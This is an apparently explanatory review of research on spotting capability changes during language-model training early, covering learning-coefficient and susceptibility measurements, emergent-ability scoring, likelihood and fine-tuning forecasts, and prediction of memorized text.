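The number nβ sets how strongly the sampling avoids weights with a high loss, and γ works as a leash that keeps the samples near the checkpoint. SGLD produces the draws by repeating a small step:

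new w = w − η · [nβ · (slope of the loss at w) + γ · (w − w*)] + √(2η) · (random noise)

where η is the step size. This is ordinary gradient descent with a leash and some noise added. The estimate is then

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

We can check this on the one-weight model. If the loss is w², then without the term that keeps samples near the trained weight, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). Their average loss is also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives ½, the correct value. The same calculation for w⁴ gives ¼.

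### Stages in the LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the LLC curve and marked a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided the 50,000-step run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned bigrams (which token tends to follow which). It then learned longer common sequences, which required it to start using token positions. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage, which ended around step 8,500, and induction heads formed in the fourth, which ended around step 17,500. The fifth stage has no such explanation, although it takes up nearly two thirds of the run.

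Every event had to fall in some stage, since the stages cover the whole run. The match is still informative because the boundaries separate different kinds of learning, and training with other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the researchers found the boundaries by smoothing a completed curve, and a developer in the middle of a run can't tell whether a curve that has levelled off will stay level, a problem discussed further in "Detecting a transition while training is still running".

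A single LLC for the whole model also doesn't show where a change took place. Barez and colleagues describe how Wang, Hoogland and others estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time. The heads' curves separated as training went on, and heads with the same function ended up with similar curves. The team found a previously undocumented group of heads that handled multigrams (common token sequences, possibly with gaps). Unlike the usual tests for induction heads, this method didn't require them to decide in advance what type of head to look for.

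In reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from the cheese-seeking agent of Elliott and colleagues. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was often in the top-left corner of the grid but could otherwise be anywhere. In the first phase, the agent moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. In the second, it headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. In the third, it went straight for the cheese. Across 25 models, the LLC estimate averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

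The LLC rose at the same time as the agent's score improved, so at these transitions a developer would have learned little from it that the score didn't already show. After an agent had mastered the task, however, its LLC gradually fell while its behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was settling on simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC therefore reflected a change that wasn't visible in performance, although safety monitoring isn't meant to detect harmless simplifications.

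### How a susceptibility works

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities to connect patterns in text with parts of a model. To estimate one:

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, and hold all the other weights fixed.
2. Use SGLD to draw several nearby settings of the component's weights.
3. For each draw, record how much the model's average loss has risen, φ = L(w) − L(w*). This is the component's observable.
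4. For the same draw, record the loss on the chosen token minus the average loss, ℓ − L.
5. Take the covariance of these two quantities over all the draws and reverse its sign.

In symbols,

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

For example, let component A be an induction head and component B a head that helps to close brackets. The first token is "sat", after the words "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The second is "slept", after the same words, and the third is a closing bracket in some other text. Three draws for each component might give these invented figures:

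| Component | Quantity | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rise in average loss, φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| A | ℓ − L for "sat" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.04 |
| A | ℓ − L for "slept" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.02 |
| A | ℓ − L for the bracket | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| B | rise in average loss, φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| B | ℓ − L for "sat" | −0.65 | −0.8 | −0.95 | +0.01 |
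| B | ℓ − L for "slept" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | ℓ − L for the bracket | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.04 |

For component A and "sat", φ differs from its average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and ℓ − L differs from its average by −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The products are 0.06, 0 and 0.06, which average 0.04, and reversing the sign gives −0.04. (Baker and colleagues take one of the averages from a separate set of draws in which all the weights vary, a refinement that the example leaves out.)

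The negative sign means that draws which damage head A raise the loss on "sat" more than they raise the average loss, as expected if A helps to predict "sat". Baker and colleagues call this expression. "Slept" has a positive susceptibility, which they call suppression, because a working induction head predicts "sat" there and damaging it makes "slept" more likely relative to other tokens. Zero means that the token's loss moves exactly with the average.

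The same number is also, up to a scaling factor, the rate at which the expected value of φ would change if the token became slightly more common in the training data. A standard result from statistical physics expresses this rate as a covariance, so one can estimate it without retraining the model.

Each token in its context has a profile with one number for each component. In the example, "sat" has the profile (−0.04, +0.01) and the bracket has (0, −0.04). Researchers can look for groups of tokens with similar profiles, assuming that the model predicts them in similar ways.

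### From known heads to an unexpected structure

Baker and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the profiles at the end of training, using the same model as Hoogland and colleagues, with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The largest pattern was common to all the heads and related to where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit. It did so in four models trained from different random starting points, so a coincidence is unlikely. However, the researchers could recognise this small pattern because they already knew which heads to expect.

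Baker and colleagues also checked that susceptibilities were not just the loss in another form. For the heads and datasets they compared, susceptibilities had very small correlations with both per-token loss and the change in loss after removing a head. This is weak evidence on its own, because pure noise would also fail to correlate with the loss. A second check helps to rule out noise. In theory, given how they mixed the data, the susceptibility of a whole dataset should be a tenth of the average over its tokens. The measured ratio was close to that, and the two quantities had a correlation of 0.96 across heads and datasets.

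The same token can have susceptibilities of opposite sign in different contexts. For one induction head, the susceptibility was positive for the slash in a web address and negative for the slash in an "either/or" phrase. The losses alone would not separate these cases unless one happened to have a higher loss.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, repeated the measurement at checkpoints throughout training and plotted the profiles on a two-dimensional map, with one point for each token in its context. They coloured the points by type, such as word endings, numbers or repeated sequences. Early in training the colours were mixed. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences moved to one side of the map and word endings to the other.

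Wang and colleagues also found, without looking for it, that tokens consisting of spaces and line breaks began to drift around step 1,000. By the end of the third stage, a cluster of spaces that came after other spaces had split off. By the end of training, it had become a "spacing fin", in which tokens further out had more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The model had apparently developed a way to count spaces. They can't yet explain how it works, and it doesn't seem to belong to a small set of heads.

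The spacing fin is the best example so far of a structure found through susceptibilities without anyone naming it first. However, the researchers had already given spacing tokens their own colour, which must have made the cluster easier to see. The mapping method, UMAP, can distort distances, although the cluster stayed separate when they changed UMAP's main setting. Spaces are also unusually frequent in this model because its tokenizer has only 5,000 tokens, so the fin might not have appeared with a larger vocabulary.

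In January 2026 the same group moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed profiles for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. They used a more systematic method than inspecting a map, an algorithm that finds sets of points with many close neighbours inside the set and few outside. It found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of one token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics. Others join different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

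A language model labelled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30, most clusters had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M and found matches for 259 clusters (50.8%). They warn against reading too much into this figure. A match shows that the two methods agree, but not that the model uses the structure.

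The clusters persisted when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the profiles with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model should distinguish more patterns, so the method is probably missing some of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as the number of dimensions grows. Their main analysis also uses a finished model, so it doesn't show when the clusters formed.

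The largest model in this line of work is a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used susceptibilities to reduce the reward model's biases. Other researchers have estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. So the calculations are possible well beyond toy models, but the detailed findings about development still come from the model with 3 million parameters.

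### How far to trust the estimates

Both measurements depend on SGLD, and Baker and colleagues say the quality of the sampling is the main limitation of their work. They write that researchers still do not understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results.

One of the settings is the leash γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the final LLC of the same model many times, changing only the sampler. The estimate shifted steadily with the logarithm of γ at every step size used. An LLC of 100 therefore means little by itself and can't be compared with an LLC of 80 from another study. Within a single run, a developer can keep the settings fixed and look only at changes in the LLC, but even this isn't entirely reliable. The weights change in size during training, so a fixed leash may be tight at one checkpoint and loose at another.

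A more basic problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues knew this but reported that estimates were stable when the samples were pulled strongly enough toward the checkpoint. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that the estimate can still come out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. If the loss near the checkpoint is a slope with no curvature, the samples drift downhill and their average loss falls below the checkpoint's. The size of the estimate then depends on how steep the slope is and how strong the pull is. Part of a change in the LLC curve could therefore come from how fast the model is still improving.

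Cai prefers to measure how much the loss varies among the samples, which avoids comparing them with the checkpoint. But one normally estimates the loss from a small batch of data, and the choice of batch adds variation too. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, batch noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at one checkpoint. After Cai subtracted this noise, the variance in all five runs dipped in mid-training and then rose, whereas the uncorrected variance had kept falling. The 77.5% figure doesn't carry over to the usual LLC estimate, which averages the loss instead of measuring its spread, but the result shows how noise can hide a turning point.

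*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* is the most demanding test so far of whether these measurements agree with what a model's components do. Ji, Wang and Sun chose a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets correctly, and worked out which parts of Pythia-1B carry it out by interfering with them one at a time and in combination. They then compared the results with the geometry of the loss for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

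The first finding was a problem for earlier work. With the usual strength of pull toward the trained weights, the SGLD draws moved each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the samples were not local in any useful sense. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions produced samples that depended almost entirely on the pull and contained hardly any information about the model. Solving this required explicitly restricting the draws to the region where predictions stay the same.

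Inside that region, much of an LLC estimate comes from ordinary curvature, which one can compute without SGLD as the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the predictions change as the weights move). Between consecutive checkpoints, changes in a component's total Fisher information correlated moderately with changes in its effect on the task (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model. The quantity closest to an LLC, a count of the directions that the data constrain, did contain information specific to each component. It tracked changes in effect across the components in general, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

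A simpler curvature measure might therefore provide much of the same information as the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues have some evidence against that. In a small transformer that learned linear regression, standard curvature measures did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did. The two studies used different models, tasks and curvature measures, so they don't resolve the question.

### The comparison with token losses

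Susceptibilities contain information that a model's current losses do not, because they connect a prediction to particular components. In an example from Baker and colleagues, repeated phrases in a legal text stand out when the words are coloured by their susceptibility for a certain head, but not when they are coloured by their loss or by how much the loss changes after removing the head.

However, a monitor would follow how each token's loss changes during training, which is a fairer baseline than the losses at one checkpoint. When a model learns to count spaces, its loss on tokens after long runs of spaces presumably falls. A developer who listed the tokens with the largest recent falls might have found the spacing fin with much less computation. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this. Another alternative is to group tokens by the slope of their loss. Gordon and colleagues note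 that this is closely related to their own method, and that when Michaud and colleagues tried it, most groups consisted of places where the next token was the same. Susceptibilities seem to be better at grouping different tokens that share a function, which would help someone interpret an alarm.

Susceptibilities may also change early. In the 3-million-parameter model, the average susceptibility of repeated sequences began to rise slowly around step 2,000, while most of the improvement in in-context learning came between steps 8,500 and 17,500. Such a gap would be advance warning in the strict sense if it were reliable. But the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads also began to strengthen around step 2,000, so measuring the heads directly would have given equally early warning to anyone who knew what to measure. The slow rise also looks significant mainly because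 the researchers knew what came next. A monitor would have to distinguish it from everything else that was slowly rising at step 2,000.

Barez and colleagues' complaint that the evidence is retrospective also applies to the LLC, because nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. They report that refined LLCs for single heads had worked only on toy models. The study of Pythia-1B, which appeared in the same month, extends the comparison to a much larger model, but the model's checkpoints had been public since 2023, and Ji, Wang and Sun had chosen in advance which skill to look for.

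## Whether rising likelihood precedes a jump in benchmark scores

Evaluators who know which skill they are looking for can write down the right answers to a set of test questions and record how much probability each checkpoint gives to those answers. This takes about as much computation as running the test, and they may not need to examine the model's internals. If the probability rises while the test score is still flat, the developer gets advance warning, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

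The disagreement goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By that definition, extrapolating the scores of smaller models can't predict an emergent ability.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the right token, p = exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. But if an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, the expected score is roughly

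score ≈ p^L

which stays close to zero until p is quite high. For a ten-token answer:

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

As the per-token probability rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 60%, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The top of the table is more relevant to monitoring. A model with a per-token probability of 0.50 would probably score zero on a 200-question test. When that probability reaches 0.70, the loss per token has nearly halved, but the score is still only 3%.

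Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the argument by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped. It improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, so the earlier tests had too few questions to detect a very low score.

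They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for which another researcher had listed emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. (This would be more telling alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules.)

Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion for AI safety, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

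I think the reassurance goes further than the argument does.

A program with one wrong token in ten usually won't run, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for anyone who wants to use the program. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise point out that the measure policymakers care about may be discontinuous. A jump in usefulness can therefore be real even when the model changes gradually. The argument is useful for monitoring because it identifies a quantity, likelihood, that changes before the benchmark score does.

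Developers already use likelihood this way when they choose training data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, describes using bits per byte (loss per byte, in base 2, where lower is better) on code, maths and general benchmarks to compare ways of ordering the data. The chosen order lowered the maths figure from 0.97 to 0.94 but raised the general one by between 0.03 and 0.09.

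The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit is false. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by measuring the probability of each token in a right answer, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the exact chance of sampling that answer. But the average loss can still mislead evaluators about how an answer will improve, because a model may learn the answer's tokens at very different times.

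Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer to resume interrupted sequences of numbers, with a label indicating which sequence came next. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence long before it learned to produce the first item from the label alone, and separate circuits handled the two steps. Checkpoints of OLMo showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation.

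If a model gives the first token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine 0.95, its chance of getting the whole answer right is 0.6%. That chance rises to 60% if the first token's probability also reaches 0.95. The probabilities of the other nine tokens can show well in advance that the model is learning something relevant, but not when it will learn to begin the answer.

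### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests add another complication, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the result on each question tracked the amount of computation used in training, across five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Grading the answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

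A model that gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly over the other three, but incorrectly if it puts the rest on one of them. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together as training computation increases, presumably in part because the model learns what kind of answer a question calls for. For instance, learning to answer with A, B, C or D might raise the probability of the right letter from one in 3,000 to one in four. This reduces the loss on that letter from 8 nats to 1.4, even though the model still can't tell which letter is right.

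The Brier score, which made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, doesn't fix this. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. The second score looks much better, although both models are only guessing.

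The gap in likelihood between the right option and the most likely wrong one, measured separately for each question, might be a more useful signal. The 2024 paper suggests modelling each wrong option this way, but leaves open whether the trends are regular enough to extrapolate.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

On some tests, even the probability of the right answer may not rise until total loss falls to a certain level. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of exam questions, and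 English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On these, all the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved.

Surprisingly, these very different tests share a threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the common factor is difficulty, since RACE, an easier reading test with a format much like MMLU's, has no threshold.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with smoother measures. The probability of the right option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score fell earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for uniform guessing, so a developer who took the fall for progress would have had a false alarm. The scoring rule therefore can't explain the flat stretch on these questions. It could still explain some of the flat stretch on GSM8K, where they used only exact match.

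The loss threshold for an ability can differ between training runs, even when researchers measure loss on the same text. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data, and the second series rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. A developer therefore may not be able to take a threshold from an earlier run and prepare more tests as the loss approaches it. Abilities may well have loss thresholds, but these also depend on the training data, and a developer can observe one directly only after some model has crossed it.

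### Fine-tuning a copy to see an ability early

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate a threshold before any model crosses it. They take a checkpoint that still performs at chance, fine-tune a copy on examples of the task, and test the copy. Fine-tuned copies rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than the originals, and more examples move this point further. By repeating the procedure with different numbers of examples D, the researchers can fit a curve for the loss E at which the ability appears:

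E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

The value for the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

Using only checkpoints with 3 billion parameters, researchers predicted the loss at which larger models would rise above chance on four tests, each time to within 0.1 nats. For MMLU, the prediction still worked when the first model to succeed was trained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for fitting. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If these ratios also held within a single training run, a developer could predict an ability that emerges at the end of the run when it was about a quarter complete in the best case, and about half complete in the worst.

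This is advance warning in the strict sense, and it works on MMLU, where the likelihood of the right option gives no warning. But it is quite fragile, since one prediction on GSM8K failed even though predictions from earlier and later cut-offs succeeded. The researchers also compared several forms of the curve on the same four tests, with the right thresholds known, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower on a new task.

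They tried a harder case with Llama 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. They predicted that models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test the prediction.

Researchers also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out something already there. The method needs labelled examples too, often a few hundred even for the smallest fine-tuning runs.

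### Single predictions that jump

The mirage argument assumes that the probability of each token rises smoothly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* by following individual predictions through training. They used five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size and a different random seed for each run. One prompt contained a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to supply. They counted the ability as present once the right digit was the model's top choice.

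All ten runs learned this task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the training step varied a lot between seeds. In the plotted run, the probability of the right digit stayed near zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Similar jumps occurred on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain these jumps, since each answer is a single token and the graph shows its probability directly.

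However, the graphs do not show whether the *loss* would have given a warning. A probability that rises from one in a million to one in a hundred still looks like zero on a graph, but the loss falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6. Baherwani and colleagues do not report whether the loss fell like this before the jumps. The checkpoints are public, so somebody could check with fairly little compute. But for most of the run they are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so an increase that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

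To find the cause, the researchers took the last checkpoint before each jump and replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the next checkpoint. An attention pattern determines how much a head draws on each earlier token. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could evidently already do much of the remaining computation. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the method can't give early warning because it needs attention patterns from a checkpoint after the jump.

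Experiments with artificial data suggest that abilities that require finding a few relevant tokens in a long text could jump with little warning. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, which the model had to discover. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell sharply when attention heads settled on the right positions. Biasing the attention towards those positions removed the flat stretches. With 32 input bits, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except the simplest patterns.

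Different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times within one run, which helps to reconcile these results with the smooth curves in the mirage paper. A large and varied test can therefore give a warning that a single question can't. For example, if 100 prompts jump at times spread evenly over 20,000 steps, the model has learned ten of them after 2,000 steps, and a developer who notices has some warning about the other ninety.

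### Whether the timing is random

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found more regularity in when abilities appear than dependence on the random seed would suggest, so records from earlier runs may help predict the next one. They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 short tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy.

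Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Copying came early in every model. Changes of case usually followed, then word forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

With 91 tasks and no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's position in the order typically differs by about 16 places between two models, compared with about 37 if the orders were unrelated. A developer could therefore predict with some confidence that copying will come before translation, but not which of two similar tasks will come first.

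The agreement between models depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues defined it as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell from 0.81 to about 0.5. They reasonably argue that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. But their main method puts all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of its learning order, so two models that fail at the same tasks will appear to agree about timing. This may account for some of the 0.81 correlation.

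The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Baherwani and colleagues looked at when different runs learn one thing, while Liu and colleagues looked at the order in which models learn many things. If the seed can shift the arrival of any skill by 30% in either direction, a skill that normally arrives at 10 billion tokens will still always come before one that normally arrives at 100 billion, but skills that normally arrive at 100 and 110 billion will often swap places. The artificial task is consistent with this, since its outputs were all about equally hard and runs with different seeds learned them in different orders.

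Some skills also appear at fairly predictable times, as copying did in Howe's 30 small transformers and many of the sudden changes did in Chang and colleagues' five runs. It seems most likely that difficulty and training data determine the rough order in which skills appear, while chance strongly affects the exact step. A direct test would be to evaluate all ten runs of one Pythia size on Liu and colleagues' tasks at closely spaced checkpoints. Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints per model and did not compare seeds.

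Combined skills did not always appear after their parts, so their order is not a fully reliable warning. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either part, but in 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. A developer who waited for both parts before testing the combination would therefore have been late in 22 cases, or 29%.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of 26 combined tasks without using the scores on those tasks, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. This is a limited kind of forecast, because the method predicts a task's accuracy at a given step from accuracy on other tasks at the *same* step, giving more weight to tasks that the model represents similarly. It also derives the held-out task's representation from prompts that the model answers correctly, so some model must already have the ability.

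Their R² is a squared correlation, which doesn't measure whether a predicted curve is too high or too low. When they based the predictions for the largest OLMo-2 model on simple tasks alone, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86 even though the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The method might save evaluators some testing, but it doesn't predict what the model will be able to do later.

### Where likelihood gives advance warning

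Likelihood is most useful for long answers whose tokens the model gradually gets better at predicting, such as sums with many digits. The loss on the right answer can then fall for a long time before the model gets a whole answer right. Likelihood also helps on large tests with questions of varied difficulty, if evaluators look at each question separately.

On multiple-choice tests, evaluators need to track the likelihood of the wrong options as well as the right one, and on hard exam questions they may see nothing useful until the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning a copy of the model is more promising for those questions. For skills that depend on a new attention pattern, nobody has shown that the likelihood of the answer gives much warning before the score rises. Measuring the relevant component of the model, as Howe did, can give more warning, but only if researchers know which component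 it is.

Tracking the likelihood of a right answer requires someone to have written that answer down. Even then, a model may be able to solve a problem while giving a low probability to the solution in the answer key, because a proof or a program can take many forms. With ordinary text, nobody has to prepare answers, because each next token serves as the right answer. Token losses on a broad probe set might therefore reveal a skill that no evaluator had listed, but only if predicting existing text draws on that skill. If a model learns to do something that nobody has done before, there may be no answer whose likelihood a developer could have tracked.

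## Whether memorized text can be spotted before training ends

Testing whether a checkpoint can recite a training passage is straightforward, because the training data contains the correct continuation. It is harder to predict partway through a run which passages the finished model will be able to recite.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models they built for studying memorization. They explain that developers care about memorization because a model can reveal personal information, reproduce copyrighted text, or memorize the answers to a benchmark, so that its score no longer measures its ability.

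Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, consider a developer who wants to keep a model from memorizing a small part of its data. They point out that the developer can't always leave that part out, because filters for personal information miss some of it. A developer may also want a model to learn from copyrighted text without being able to recite it.

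### What counts as memorized

Biderman and colleagues apply the usual 32-token test to the start of each training sequence, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. Much of the later work on Pythia does the same.

A model can pass this test and still be unlikely to produce the passage in ordinary use. If the model ranked the right token first every time but gave it a probability of only 0.4, it would pass, yet random sampling would produce the whole continuation about once in five trillion tries. Partial matches are also hard to interpret. Biderman and colleagues also score a continuation by the share of tokens that match. In their illustration, a model that changes Jane Doe of the United States to John Doe of the United Kingdom scores 0.7.

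The result also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the continuation tested. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) used 50-token continuations and found that longer prompts reveal more memorization. Some of this effect occurs because more context makes any text easier to predict. GPT-2, which was not trained on the dataset in question, was also nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prompts as with 50-token ones. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) compared ordinary training with a method that also teaches models to fill gaps. The gap-filling models more often recovered short or partly matching stretches, while the ordinary ones more often gave high confidence to long exact continuations. Which kind of model seems to memorize more can therefore depend on the length of the stretch tested.

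A pass doesn't always mean that the model has stored the passage, either. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide the passages that Pythia models reproduce into three types:

- *Recited* passages occur at least six times in the training data. Software licences and Bible verses are typical.
- *Reconstructed* passages follow a simple template, such as a numbered list, so a model could complete them without ever having trained on them.
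- *Recollected* passages are rarer and follow no such template.

Most memorized passages in every model are recited. Recollected passages matter most for privacy, since someone's personal details may occur only a few times in the training data. The recollected share of memorized passages grows with model size, from 4.5% at 70 million parameters to 11.3% at 12 billion. But many recollected passages are legal or religious texts, which Prashanth and colleagues suspect are slight variations on common text.

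### Forecasts from small models and early checkpoints

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorization through training in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction given the preceding training text. This measures accuracy on the training data, so it also counts many tokens that a model gets right only because it has learned grammar.

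Their experiments on forgetting are more relevant to monitoring. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of new text, then resumed normal training and measured how many of the batch's tokens it still predicted correctly. Accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, higher in larger models, though some of that difference may exist because larger models predict any text better. In many of these experiments, the loss on the batch kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so watching only the loss would have overstated how much the model was forgetting. Nouns and numbers were memorized fastest, which is bad for privacy because they include names and phone numbers.

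Biderman and colleagues then tried to forecast which individual sequences a large model would memorize. They used two cheap predictors, namely the sequences that a smaller finished model had memorized and the sequences that an early checkpoint of the same model had memorized. Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished large model did memorize. Recall is the share of its memorized sequences that the predictor caught. For Pythia-12B, they found:

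| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint, 16% of the way through | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B checkpoint, 58% of the way through | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint, 86% of the way through | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The checkpoint figures cover only sequences that had already appeared in training by the first of these checkpoints. If the finished model can recite 1,000 of them, the checkpoint at 16% can recite about 545. Those include 500 of the 1,000, so testing that checkpoint would miss the other 500.

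Biderman and colleagues care more about recall than precision, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying for a full run and getting a model that leaks memorized text. An earlier draft reported substantially higher recall because of an error in their code. They concluded that neither predictor is reliable unless the developer spends a sizable fraction of the full training budget on it.

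The same numbers are more encouraging for early detection, though. When an early checkpoint can recite a passage, the finished model usually can too, so a developer who tests for this will catch half of the cases with most of the run still ahead. Catching the other half this early requires a signal that changes before the model can recite the whole passage. Loss is the natural candidate because it may fall before then, much as the likelihood of a long answer can rise before a model gets the answer entirely right.

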